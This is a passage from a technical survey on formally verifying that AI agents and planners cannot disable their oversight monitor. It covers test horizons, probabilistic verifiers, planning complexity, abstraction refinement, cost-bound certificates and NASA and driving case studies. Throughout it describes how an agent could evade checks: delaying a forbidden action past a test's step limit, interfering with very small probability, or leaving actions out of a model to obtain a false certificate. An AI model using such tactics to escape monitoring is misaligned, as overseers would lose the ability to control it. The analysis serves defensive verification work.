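The plan d_T is unusual because it was written to defeat its checker. To see how often tests miss other unsafe programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested them for different numbers of steps. Of these, 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2 percent, a 16-step test 2.9 percent and a 32-step test 0.2 percent. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

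At every length, at least half of the unsafe programs had performed the forbidden action by step six. A separate experiment covered all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions that used two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program in that set performed the action by step six. So a short test usually catches an unsafe program when nothing in particular makes it delay the action.

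These rates are poor evidence about agents. They leave out programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle's methods could not determine, and some of those may be the ones that delay longest. More importantly, the rates describe random strings of instructions, whereas an agent writes code for a purpose, and ordinary jobs often include long waits. A backup script that runs at two in the morning may do nothing visible for billions of machine steps.

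A planner can also add a delay to pass the test. In another of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program counts down from a number d and then acts at step 2d + 3. Setting d to 63 is enough to delay the action until step 129, after a 128-step test has ended. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps.

For the requirement about secrets, even a test of 4,096 steps wrongly rejected up to 0.37 percent of the compliant programs of a given length. The wrongly rejected programs publish the same endless sequence whatever the secret's value, but the speed depends on that value, so the two outputs differ in length whenever the test stops.

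### Nayebi's decidable island

Nayebi shows that no program can check every agent over unlimited time, then describes a "decidable island" where checking is supposed to be efficient. The verifier picks a number of interaction steps, H, that is at most polynomial in the size of the agent's description and a few other parameters. An agent counts as safe if the probability that it violates corrigibility within H steps is exactly zero. Nayebi states that a randomised program can decide this in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which puts the problem in the class BPP.

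The proof does not establish this. Its verifier runs the agent many times and records a 1 for each run with a violation and a 0 for each run without. It adds random noise to each result to protect private data, then outputs "safe" if the average is below one quarter. If an agent stops the monitor in one run out of ten, the average will be close to 0.1 given enough runs, and the verifier will output "safe".

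The stated error bound is even looser than the threshold. Nayebi chooses the number of runs so that the average will probably fall within 0.5 of the true probability. That would allow an agent that interferes with probability 0.7 to score 0.22 and pass, and an agent that never interferes to score 0.3 and fail. More runs would fix both cases. But no fixed number of runs can separate zero from every positive probability, because an agent can toss a coin forty times and interfere only if every toss lands heads, which has a probability of one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

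A cleverer test that does not rely on sampling is also unlikely to establish the claim. For any logical formula with n true-or-false variables, one can write an agent that tosses a coin to set each variable, checks whether the resulting values make the formula true, and stops the monitor only if they do. If s of the 2ⁿ possible assignments satisfy the formula, the agent interferes with probability s/2ⁿ, which is zero if and only if the formula has no solution.

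A program that decided exact zero could therefore decide whether any formula is unsatisfiable. This makes the problem coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP, of which unsatisfiability is the standard example. If a randomised program could solve it in polynomial time, such programs could also solve every problem in NP, which includes deciding whether a formula has a solution. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible.

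The verifier can still get an exact answer by treating each coin toss as an unknown variable. "The probability is zero" then becomes "no combination of tosses leads to interference", which is a bounded model checking query. A SAT solver can sometimes answer such queries quickly, but no known method always does. Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. It can distinguish agents that never interfere from those that interfere at or above a chosen rate, such as once in a thousand runs, and the number of runs needed depends on that rate.

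The workshop version of the paper, published in February 2026, has the same problem. Nayebi still requires a probability of exactly zero, still claims that this can be decided efficiently, and refers readers to the extended version for the proofs. In slides for a talk at the workshop in January 2026, Nayebi recommended "probabilistic guarantees under repeated audits", which is closer to what the sampling argument supports. Repeated audits would soon expose an agent that interferes in a tenth of its runs, but almost certainly not one that interferes in one run in a trillion.

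### How hard planning is in a finite model

Models with finitely many states avoid the halting problem, since a program could in principle visit every state, but the work grows as engineers add variables. STRIPS, a standard way of writing planning problems, uses preconditions and effects like those in the maintenance model. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) recounts. A program can therefore solve the problem using memory polynomial in the size of the description, and every other problem that can be solved within such a memory limit can be translated into a planning problem.

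The memory bound comes from splitting plans in half. To check whether the agent can get from one state to another in at most 2ⁿ steps, a program tries each possible midpoint and checks whether the agent can cover each half in at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps, reusing the same memory for the second half. With 24 variables, as in the maintenance model with the counter, there are 24 levels of splitting. Storing one 24-bit midpoint at each level takes 576 bits, plus some bookkeeping. The method can be extremely slow because it may try all 16.8 million midpoints at every level. A practical program would instead keep a table of the states it had already reached, and at this size the table fits easily in memory.

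To prove the other half of the result, Bylander encoded a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as a planning problem. Variables describe the tape and the machine's state, and each action carries out one step of the computation. Deciding whether a plan exists then means deciding whether the computation reaches a certain outcome. Proving that no interfering plan exists is just as hard, because a program that decides whether there is a plan also decides whether there isn't.

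Simple actions do not make the general problem easier. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* shows that it remains PSPACE-complete when every action changes one variable and has at most two preconditions, which disproves a conjecture of Bylander's. All five actions of the maintenance model fit that description, but the model is easy because it has only four variables. Other models with equally simple actions can be as hard as any. Richer actions do not raise the complexity class. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) proves PSPACE-completeness for a family of planning languages, from plain STRIPS to considerably more expressive ones.

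A bound on plan length lowers the theoretical difficulty if the bound is polynomial in the size of the model. Finding a plan within such a bound is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone given a plan can check it quickly by stepping through its actions.

To see why it is as hard as anything in NP, suppose the server has m locks and n switches, and the agent can set each switch once, to on or off. A lock opens if at least one of the switches listed for it is in the position the lock requires, and stop works only when all the locks are open. The switches are the variables of a formula, and the locks are its conditions. An interfering plan of at most n + m + 1 steps exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Proving that there is no such plan is therefore coNP-complete, like proving that the formula has no solution.

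The bound has to be small in value. A bound of 2ⁿ steps takes only n + 1 binary digits to write, but it covers every shortest plan in a model with n variables, so the problem is PSPACE-complete again.

Even very short plans can be hard to rule out in a large model. With 500 available actions, there are about 10²⁷ possible sequences of ten. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (2012) shows that STRIPS planning, measured by plan length, is complete for a class called W[2]. This makes it one of the hardest problems in that class, so there is probably no method for solving it whose running time grows steeply with plan length but only moderately with the size of the model.

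These results describe the hardest problems of each kind, and planners often do much better. According to *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011), Bylander attributed the gap to analysis and algorithms tailored to particular domains. A verifier can exploit the same regularities, as when a three-variable invariant is enough to verify a model with a million-step counter. But a verifier that succeeds on one server configuration may fail on the next.

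### Restricting agents and demanding proofs

In the 2025 paper, Nayebi lists three responses to undecidability: restrict agents to a class that a program can check, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. The paper describes the first as unlikely in practice. The 2026 talk, by contrast, presents specifying an agent's utilities as such a restriction. This helps only while the agent keeps those utilities, but Nayebi's impossibility result is about agents that an attacker may have modified.

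Restricting the tools is more robust because the restriction still holds after an attacker changes the agent's values. If the server accepts only the five maintenance actions and enforces the approval rule, the same finite model applies to the modified agent as to the original. Adding a tool that runs arbitrary scripts would remove this protection, unless the scripts ran somewhere they could not affect the monitor or the key.

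In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that finiteness helps verification less than it seems to. A program can check any one finite system, although the problem is PSPACE-hard, but no program can decide, for every property, whether it holds in all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that verifying a self-modifying agent requires this wider guarantee, because the agent's next version could be any finite system.

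The objection is strong against a single certificate meant to remain valid through every future change. It is much weaker against an operator who blocks each modification until the new version has passed its own check, because each check requires a proof about only one finite system. The operator must then refuse or delay a modification whenever its check does not finish.

Pérez-Acle proves an exact condition for when a gatekeeper can do its job without judging every plan correctly. Let P be the set of safe plans and O the set of plans the gatekeeper must admit. A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can admit everything in O and nothing outside P exactly when a program can decide membership in some set A that contains all of O and nothing outside P.

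For the original maintenance agent, the list could be all valid sequences of open, work and close. This list lets the agent do its job, and none of its plans stops the monitor. It leaves out some safe plans, such as opening the window, fetching the key and never using it, but the operator does not have to admit those. If the operator insisted on admitting every safe program an agent could write in a general-purpose language, O would equal P and the halting problem would apply again.

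Crude lists of forbidden actions can reject a lot of harmless behaviour. Pérez-Acle examined every machine with three, four or five states in a simple class, and admitted only those that contained no forbidden action. This rule admitted 71.9 percent of the safe three-state machines, but only 47.3 percent of the safe five-state ones. The safe machines it rejected all contained a forbidden action that they never reached.

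A more permissive gatekeeper can accept any plan that comes with a proof of its safety. In this approach, called proof-carrying code, whoever submits the plan does the hard work of finding the proof, and the gatekeeper only has to check it. The Linux kernel applies a related rule to small extension programs. Its verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless. Neither method conflicts with the time-limit theorem, which concerns checkers that must give a correct answer for every plan.

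If a gatekeeper never certifies an unsafe plan, some safe plans have no proof that it will accept. Pérez-Acle constructs such a plan for any gatekeeper of this kind. The plan searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the gatekeeper would have certified an unsafe plan, so none exists. The search therefore never succeeds, and the plan is safe. The plan is as long as the gatekeeper's code plus a roughly constant amount, which was between 938 and 949 characters for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters.

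The operator loses nothing by refusing that plan, since it does no useful work. Refusing a useful plan because it has no short proof means losing its benefits, and such plans probably exist even under a time limit. Pérez-Acle notes that if every plan had a short, quickly checkable certificate showing whether it was safe for T steps, then every problem solvable in exponential time would belong to NP. Nobody has ruled this out, but few complexity theorists expect it. If an agent submits a useful plan without a proof, the operator has to either run it in a sandbox or reject it.

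## Abstraction and certificates that cover every plan below a cost

The repaired maintenance model has four reachable states, and a program can visit them all immediately. Real servers have many more settings. Suppose the agent can also switch thirty services on and off, each independently of everything else. The model then needs a true-or-false variable, or flag, for each service, and each flag doubles the number of reachable states. Thirty flags raise the number from 4 to 4 × 2³⁰, or about 4.3 billion.

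Verification researchers call this exponential growth "state explosion". A program that visits a million states per second needs about 72 minutes for the model with thirty flags and 51 days for one with forty. Yavuz (2017) observes in *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* that every model checker, however well optimised, runs out of memory, fails to converge or returns no verdict on some systems.

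The flags are unrelated to the monitor. The invariant "a is false, k is false and m is true" still holds, and the sixty new actions for switching services on and off cannot affect it. A program that receives only the model cannot identify the flags as irrelevant in advance, but it can use abstraction to detect this.

### Giving the agent more than it has

An abstraction is a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. An easy way to build one is to keep some variables and delete every mention of the others. If we keep only m, the stop action loses both its preconditions and can run immediately, while the open, fetch, work and close actions no longer change anything.

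The agent in this abstraction is more powerful than the real one, so a proof that it cannot stop the monitor also holds for the real agent. Any plan from the original model can still run in the abstraction, because we have only removed preconditions, and it changes the kept variables exactly as before. A plan that stops the monitor in the original therefore also stops it in the abstraction.

Yavuz gives the condition for abstractions that group states in some other way. Any group that contains a start state must itself be a start state, and whenever the original has a step from one state to another, the abstraction must have a step from the first state's group to the second's.

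Finding an abstract plan that interferes with oversight does not prove that the real agent can interfere, because the plan may be spurious, meaning that the real agent cannot carry it out. For the same reason, an abstraction of this kind cannot show that the agent is still able to do its job.

Some claims about oversight concern what people can do, for example that an operator can shut the agent down whatever it does. For these claims, an abstraction that adds behaviour is unsafe, because it might give the operator a move she does not really have. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) treats such claims as games between two players. In the abstraction, player 1, here the operator, can make a move only if it is available in every original state of the group, while player 2 can make a move that is available in at least one. If player 1 wins the abstract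 game, she also wins the original, because there she has at least as many options and her opponent has no more.

This method requires the operator to be player 1 and the agent to be player 2. If someone swaps the roles and keeps only m in the original, unrepaired model, the abstraction removes Stop because it is unavailable in some states where the monitor runs. A search of that abstraction then finds no way to turn the monitor off, although the real agent can do it in three steps.

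### Adding detail only where a plan fails

Abstraction refinement starts with a very coarse abstraction and adds detail as needed. A program searches the abstraction for an interfering plan. If there is none, the proof is complete. If there is one, the program replays it in the original model. A plan that works there is a genuine counterexample. If some action cannot run, the program adds a variable from the failed precondition to the abstraction and searches again.

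On the repaired model, the loop takes three rounds:

| Variables kept | Abstract states | Shortest plan that stops the monitor | Why it fails in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 2 | stop | The agent has no key and the window is shut |
| m, k | 4 | fetch, stop | Nobody has given approval and the window is shut |
| m, k, a | 8 | none | – |

In the final abstraction, fetch needs an approval that no action supplies, so the agent can never leave the start state. The flags never cause a plan to fail, so the loop never adds them to the abstraction, which has eight states however many flags the server has.

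The result depends slightly on which variable the program adds. The plan "fetch, stop" fails on two preconditions. If the program adds w instead of a, the next round produces the plan "open, fetch, stop". The program then has to add a as well and ends with sixteen abstract states. On the original model, where fetch needs no approval, the loop also finds "open, fetch, stop", but the replay succeeds, so the engineer knows that the danger is real.

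Chatterjee and colleagues refine more selectively, splitting only the groups of states where a distinction matters. In the repaired model, we begin with two groups, "monitor on" and "monitor off". The abstract agent can move from the first to the second in one step. Only states with the window open and the key in hand actually allow that step, so we split them off from the rest of the first group. After two more similar splits there are five groups, and no path leads from the start to "monitor off". The group containing the start consists of exactly the states in which a and k are false and m is true, so refinement yields the invariant from the induction proof without anyone having to guess it.

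### When refinement keeps everything or never ends

In a finite model, a loop that adds at least one variable per round must end, but it may have to add every variable first. Suppose "stop" works only when an odd number of the thirty services are on, and the agent can only switch services two at a time. All thirty are off at the start, so the number that are on is always even and the agent can never stop the monitor. If the abstraction leaves out any of the flags, the total could be odd, and the search returns the spurious plan "stop". The loop therefore has to keep all thirty flags, which alone have about a billion combinations of settings.

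Predicate abstraction avoids this by recording whether chosen statements, called predicates, are true instead of keeping whole variables. Here the predicate "an odd number of services are on" is enough. It is false at the start, no action makes it true, and stop requires it to be true. Together with m, it gives an abstraction with four states.

Choosing the predicates is the hard part. Suppose instead that the action wait adds 2 to an integer counter that starts at 0, and that stop works only when the counter is 7. A program might begin with the predicate "the counter is 7" and, whenever a plan fails, add the value the counter would have needed one wait earlier. The first spurious plan ends in one wait and then stop. After the program adds "the counter is 5", the next plan ends in two waits and then stop. The program then adds 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on, and never finishes if the model sets no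 lower limit on the counter. The predicate "the counter is even" would have shown in one round that stop can never work.

Better rules for choosing predicates help with many models, but no rule can work for all of them. A model with unbounded integers can represent any computer program, so a refinement method that always stopped with the right answer would solve the halting problem.

To illustrate the problem, Yavuz uses two processes that share a resource. Each process takes a numbered ticket and waits its turn, and the aim is to prove that the two never use the resource at the same time. Ticket numbers grow without limit, so a program that computes the relevant states exactly never finishes. Widening solves this by replacing the growing set of states with a larger one that eventually stops growing. Even in the larger set, there is no way for both processes to use the resource at once, so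 the proof succeeds.

Yavuz's own method combines widening with predicates. In the ticket example, it can replace z with the predicates "z = 1" and "z < 1" and leave the ticket numbers as ordinary integers. If a process enters while z is below 1, the abstraction allows z to become 1 or stay below 1, because it no longer records that z was 0. When a spurious counterexample appears, the program checks whether the predicates or the widening caused it, then adds predicates or postpones the widening accordingly. The number of solver queries needed to build the abstraction can grow exponentially with the number of predicates.

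### Model checkers in competition

Annual competitions test these methods on problems that developers did not choose to favor their own tools. In the software competition, tools must determine, among other things, whether a C program can ever reach a forbidden line. SV-COMP (2026) ranks CPAchecker first in that category, ESBMC-kind second and Symbiotic third. CPAchecker's methods include predicate abstraction with refinement, and ESBMC-kind uses k-induction. According to Beyer and Strejček (2026), the 2026 edition added new categories and changed its support for witnesses, files that record the grounds for a verdict.

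A separate contest uses models of concurrent systems. *Model Checking Contest results for 2025* (Kordon, Hulin-Hubard and colleagues, 2025) lists 142 models in 1,855 versions, with 24,115 queries. The queries fell into six classes, as they did in *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026). One class covers the size of the state space, and another covers whether the system can reach a given condition. A search for interfering plans is a query of the second kind.

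Eleven teams entered the 2025 hardware competition, according to the HWMCC slides. Six tools competed in the main safety track, but only one competed in the liveness track, which had 264 problems. An engineer therefore has fewer tested tools for proving that every shutdown request eventually takes effect, with no deadline, than for proving that the monitor never stops.

The safety track of the 2024 Hardware Model Checking Competition also required tools to justify their answers with certificates, and eight competing tools did so. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (2025) reports that the winner, rIC3, did better than ABC, a leading checker that produces no certificates, even when rIC3's time included checking the certificates.

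However, checking a certificate can be slow. On one problem from the 2024 competition, rIC3 finished in 823 seconds, but the older solver MiniSat needed more than ten hours for one of the checks that validate rIC3's certificate.

### Every plan that costs less than 7

The final group of states in the repaired model can serve as a certificate. Regardless of how the group was found, a checker only has to confirm that it contains the start state, that it contains no state with the monitor off, and that no action leads out of it. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced such certificates for planning in 2017 to prove that a problem has no solution at all.

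The original model has no such certificate, because the agent really can stop the monitor. But it may still be possible to prove that the agent cannot afford to. Dold and colleagues do this by attaching to each state the cost the agent has spent so far. Their lower-bound certificates contain a condition on pairs of a state and a cost, together with proofs of three lemmas:

- The initial state lemma: the condition holds at the start with nothing spent.
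- The inductivity lemma: if the condition holds and the agent takes an action, it still holds for the new state and the new total. The proof may ignore actions that take the total to B or beyond.
- The goal lemma: in any goal state that satisfies the condition, the agent has spent at least B.

Suppose a plan reached the goal at a cost below B. The condition would hold at the start and after every action, so it would hold in the goal state. The goal lemma would then imply that the plan costs at least B, which is a contradiction.

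In the maintenance model, let fetch again cost 5 and every other action 1. The standard form lists only variables that must be true in the goal, so we add a variable "stopped", which begins false and which stop makes true. The condition for B = 7 has three parts:

- If w is true, the agent has spent at least 1.
- If k is true, the agent has spent at least 6.
- If stopped is true, the agent has spent at least 7.

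At the start all three variables are false, so the condition holds with nothing spent. The goal lemma is the third part. For the inductivity lemma, we check each action:

| Action | What the agent must have spent before | What it has spent after | Why the condition still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | at least 0 | at least 1 | w needs 1 |
| fetch | at least 1, since w is true | at least 6 | k needs 6 |
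| stop | at least 6, since k is true | at least 7 | stopped needs 7 |
| work, close | at least 1 (work) or 0 (close) | 1 more than before | neither makes w, k or stopped true |

No plan that stops the monitor costs less than 7. The bound is exact because the plan *open*, *fetch*, *stop* costs 7. Adding thirty flags would leave the condition unchanged and introduce sixty more actions, each as easy to check as *work*.

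The certificate also works when the open and close actions have zero cost and the agent can repeat them without limit. The condition "k needs 5, stopped needs 6" then proves that no plan of any length can stop the monitor at a total cost below 6.

If the real costs are higher than the ones in the model, the proof remains valid, because the agent has then used more of its budget in every state. If they are lower, the proof may fail. For example, an agent that finds the administrator's key in an old log at a cost of 1 can stop the monitor at a cost of 3. The engineer should therefore set each action's cost to the lowest it could ever be, which may be far below the usual cost. Someone also has to enforce the budget and, as with step limits, must not renew it while the window is open and the agent holds the key, because stopping the monitor then costs only 1.

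### How a planner writes the certificate

Dold and colleagues write everything as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. For B = 7, four bits record the cost. The statement r, "the agent has spent at least 6", is true exactly when

c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ + 8c₃ ≥ 6

and the second part of the condition becomes (1 − k) + r ≥ 1. A formula of plain "and", "or" and "not" could express the same arithmetic, but at greater length. The inductivity lemma needs only two copies of the variables, one for before the action and one for after. As the slides for the conference talk, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Planning*, note, this resembles the SAT formula for a one-step plan.

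The planner can find the condition itself. Many planners estimate the remaining cost with the maximum heuristic, or h-max, which assumes that variables never become false again and that a set of preconditions costs only as much as its most expensive member. In the maintenance model, w costs 1 and the key costs 1 + 5 = 6. The key is the most expensive precondition of stop, so stopping the monitor costs 6 + 1 = 7. These are the numbers in the worked certificate. The planner would also record that finishing the task costs at least 2, which is true but does not affect the result.

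The h-max estimate can be much too low. If the stop action also needed a security code that cost 4 to obtain, the lowest-cost interfering plan would cost 11. H-max would still return 7, because it counts only the precondition with the highest cost.

Abstraction gives another estimate. A pattern database keeps only a few variables and stores the lowest cost of reaching the goal from each abstract state. If we keep only "stopped", the database gives a bound of 1 for the maintenance model. Adding k raises the bound to 6, and adding w raises it to 7. Dold and colleagues turn each database into a condition that holds for a state when the amount spent plus the stored cost is at least B, so refining the abstraction can yield a certificate with a higher bound.

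When no single estimate is good enough, a planner searches. At each step, the A* algorithm explores the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. A proof-logging version records every state it explores and the cost of reaching it. For every state it has reached but not explored, the heuristic supplies a proof that finishing from there would bring the total cost to at least B. The final condition joins all of these with "or". The planner determines B only when it finds a plan, so it uses placeholders for B during the search and fills them in at the end.

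State explosion can therefore make the certificate very large too. If A* has to explore a billion states, the certificate lists all of them. A better format would not always help, because if every model without an interfering plan had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, PSPACE would equal NP, which few complexity theorists expect.

### The price of a written proof

Dold and colleagues prove that logging slows A* by at most a constant factor if generating the heuristic's proofs also adds at most a constant factor. They show that pattern databases meet this condition, but with h-max, the proof work for some actions grows in proportion to the number of variables. These results describe how the overhead grows, so logging could still make a planner 10 percent slower or ten times slower.

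Experiments with related formats suggest that the overhead of producing certificates can be small or large. *Certifying Pareto Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* reports average overheads of 14 to 29 percent for solvers that log proofs for VeriPB, the checker that Dold and colleagues also use. Those solvers optimise several objectives at once and do no planning. An earlier format for planning, by Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), made A* about ten times slower on average. With the h-max heuristic, A* solved 793 problems without logging. With logging, it wrote certificates for 652, of which 558 were confirmed.

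Certificates for unsolvable problems have a longer record. In 2018 Eriksson, Röger and Helmert replaced their first format with one that can combine several kinds of reasoning in a single proof, and tested both formats on 697 problems. The planners had thirty minutes and two gibibytes of memory per problem, and the checker had four hours.

| A* guided by | Proved unsolvable, no certificate | 2017 format: written, confirmed | 2018 format: written, confirmed |
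|---|---|---|---|
| h-max | 211 | 135, 125 | 168, 167 |
| Merge-and-shrink (an abstraction) | 230 | 200, 163 | 191, 184 |

The newer format was often far more compact, in the most extreme case shrinking a certificate from 19.2 gibibytes to 60 kibibytes. Certificates from property-directed reachability (PDR), the frame-based algorithm that looks for an invariant one step at a time, require even fewer resources. On a similar set of 704 problems, Eriksson and Helmert's planner proved 388 unsolvable and wrote certificates for 384 of them. The certificates averaged less than half a mebibyte, and the checker confirmed 382 within two hours each.

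By these numbers, an engineer who requires certificates for oversight loses few of the results that PDR can deliver, but may lose a fifth of those from A* with h-max. However, the problems come from planning research, and none models an agent with access to its own monitor.

The 2018 experiments also revealed that one planner was not running the algorithm its designers had described. The checker at first rejected the planner's certificates in two groups of problems, because the planner was using extra facts, about variables that can never be true together, that its published description did not mention. Once the researchers added those facts to the proofs, the checker accepted them. Ordinary tests had not shown the discrepancy, since the planner's answers were right.

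### Who checks the checker

A certificate lets users trust a smaller program instead of the planner. The verifier that Dold and colleagues describe reads the planning problem, the certificate and the bound. It confirms that the constraints encode the problem correctly and passes the three proofs to VeriPB. In *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, Koops, Le Berre and colleagues (2025) present a toolchain that adds CakePB, a formally verified proof checker. They note that earlier work on pseudo-Boolean proof logging had mostly produced prototypes, which were too slow for everyday use.

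In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Traytel (2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that a valid certificate for B in this format rules out every plan that costs less than B, and that a finished A* search with h-max or a pattern database yields a valid certificate. The formalization does not cover claims about the length of the proofs, and hence about overhead.

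Language models wrote much of this formalisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash worked on the part up to the main theorem under close human direction, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest with little help. Isabelle checks each step the same way regardless of who wrote it, so an operator could accept a certificate even from the agent whose plans it limits. The operator would still have to write the planning problem or check it line by line. Otherwise, the agent could leave an action out of the model and obtain a valid certificate for a server on which it can stop the monitor.

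## Case studies of planners checked before use

In May 1999, NASA put the Remote Agent, an experimental control program, in charge of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It was the first time artificial intelligence had controlled a working spacecraft. The program had three parts: a planner that produced sequences of tasks, an executive that carried them out, and Livingstone, which diagnosed failures. For safety, the designers included a single command that disabled the whole agent. Either the ground team or the spacecraft's fault protection could send it.

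NASA engineers ran model checkers on models written for all three parts. They were looking for ordinary faults, not ways to block the safety net, but they had a rare chance to compare their checks with what later happened in flight.

### The Remote Agent before and after flight

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how they modelled the core of the executive in 1997. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines in the input language of Spin, a model checker that explores states one by one. Tasks on the spacecraft lock the conditions they depend on, such as a camera being on. The engineers checked two properties:

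- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it ends, either by itself or because the executive aborts it.

Spin covered every state of each version of the model, typically between 3,000 and 200,000 states, in 20 seconds or less. It found five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The programmers thought that testing would probably have missed these errors. Building the model took twelve person-weeks, and running the checks took about a week.

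One of the errors was in a monitoring program that compared the locks with the condition of the spacecraft. The program checked for new events and went to sleep if there were none, so it missed any failure that occurred between those two steps. The engineers recommended making the steps indivisible.

Less than a day after the Remote Agent took control in 1999, the executive froze because two threads, parts of the program that run side by side, were each waiting for an event only the other could supply. The cause was the same error pattern in a different part of the code. More than 300 hours of system testing had not triggered it. The ground team used low-level commands to collect data, interrupted the experiment and completed it later that week.

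The 1997 check therefore covered the whole model, but the model left out the code that failed. Every error the engineers found in the model was also in the Lisp. However, they had simplified the Lisp informally, without proving that the model kept every error, so the Lisp could have contained others.

### Models with many states and short paths

Livingstone diagnoses faults and does not plan, but its models are also transition systems. Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan, in *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, automatically translated these models for SMV, a model checker that represents whole sets of states as logical conditions. The Deep Space 1 model was several thousand lines long. The researchers checked that exactly one transition applied in each situation and that every component could reach each of its modes. They found several minor bugs that extensive testing had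 missed. Models of two mobile robots had been tested much less and contained significant bugs, including modes that the robot could never enter.

In *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, Pecheur describes a Livingstone model of a plant for making rocket fuel on Mars. The model has a huge number of states, but all of them are within three transitions of the start. Checking every run of up to three steps would therefore settle any safety property of this model for runs of every length. SMV processed the model in under a minute. Pecheur expects Livingstone models generally to be broad and shallow, because they list what is possible at each moment and put few constraints on the order of events. Shallow models suit bounded checks, but a single counter can make a model very deep.

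For the planner itself, Pecheur reports only preliminary experiments on a small robot model. Engineers translated the model by hand and removed its timing information. The experiments revealed several flaws that testing had missed. The model checker SMV took 0.05 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for Spin, another model checker.

Pecheur also points out that a correct model does not guarantee a correct planner. Planners use shortcuts and may fail to find a plan that exists. If the model contains no interfering plan, this weakness is harmless, but a bug that makes the planner output a sequence the model forbids would not be. Pecheur proposes running the real planning software in a simulator while a test program systematically varies the faults and timings. This tests the code that will be used in flight, but covers fewer situations than checking a model.

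### Why 2.5 billion states gave only a probability

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied the model checker Spin to planning models for spacecraft. *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005) presents the method as a guarantee that possible plans have certain desirable properties. Shrinah and Eder describe one of the checks. The model had two activities that produced data, two that consumed it, and a buffer that held four blocks. The engineers checked whether every plan would schedule five data-producing activities. Spin found a counterexample, a plan that runs both consuming activities first, while the buffer is empty, and then fills the buffer with four blocks, leaving no room for a fifth.

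Havelund, Groce and colleagues automated the translation in *Automated Testing of Planning Models*. They studied Aspen, a planner that controlled the Earth Observer 1 satellite. Engineers had usually tested Aspen's models by generating about a hundred plans and inspecting them by hand.

The satellite's model had over 100 activities and about 7,300 lines, which became about 4,000 lines for Spin. Its designers worried that a plan might have one instrument write to the data recorder while another was reading from it. Spin found no such plan among 10 million states, or in a larger run that covered 2.5 billion states in eight hours on eight processors.

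The researchers claim only "with high probability" that no unsafe plans exist, because Spin did not store the states in full. It used bit-state hashing, which assigns each state a position in a large table and marks that position. If two states share a position, Spin treats the second as already visited and does not explore beyond it. With one mark per state, a one-gigabyte table has about eight billion positions. The chance that a new state lands on a marked position is about one in 800 after 10 million marks and almost one in three after 2.5 billion. Using several marks per state reduces the risk while the table is fairly empty.

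A single collision can make the search miss every state beyond it. In the original maintenance model, the agent can reach only one new state from the start, the one with the window open. If that state shared a position with the start state, the search would end there and report that the monitor always runs.

Havelund and colleagues do not calculate the probability or estimate the total number of states, so the share of the plan space they covered is unknown. The phrase "with high probability" means that Spin would probably have found an unsafe plan if one existed, not that a planner is unlikely to find one that Spin missed. The translation also left out durations, real numbers and priorities, and a programmer had to replace some functions by hand.

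### A driving planner in commercial development

More recently, in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues checked a motorway planner that Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing. They automatically translated more than 1,000 lines of lane-changing code, combined the result with a model of traffic, and checked whether the car could ever hit one in front of it. The traffic model had three lanes, one-second steps and perfect sensors. Other cars could drive rudely but never make a crash unavoidable.

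The model checker found two ways the planner could crash, both within seven steps. In the first, the planner tracked only the nearest car ahead. When that car moved aside, the planner accelerated towards another that was braking hard. In the second, the planner checked only the adjacent lane and merged into the middle lane just as a car from the far lane did the same. The engineers replayed both crashes in the full driving software and confirmed them.

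Bounded checks found a crash in about twenty minutes with ten other cars on the road. Methods with no limit on plan length averaged 16.6 hours with three other cars, and the only run to finish with four took 5.7 days. These figures exclude runs that never finished. Every run that finished found a crash, so the times don't indicate how long a proof of safety would take.

The team proved the property for a corrected stand-in planner of about 100 lines. They write that it is unclear what such a proof means for the real system, since that also depends on whether the traffic model allows everything that can happen on a road.

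### Plans that the planner would never return

Shrinah and Eder object that the planner could never have returned the plan that Spin found in the buffer example, because the goal was to schedule five data-producing activities and that plan schedules only four. A designer who mistakes such a plan for a real fault may restrict the model needlessly, which can block useful plans or introduce real faults. Havelund and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty with Aspen. Planning models contain dead ends, so it makes sense to check a property only on runs that reach a goal.

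Shrinah and Eder define a valid planning counterexample as a plan that reaches the goal, breaks the safety property and is not redundant. A plan is redundant if some of its actions, in the same order, would reach the goal without the rest.

To search for such plans with Spin, they combine the safety property p and the goal g in one formula:

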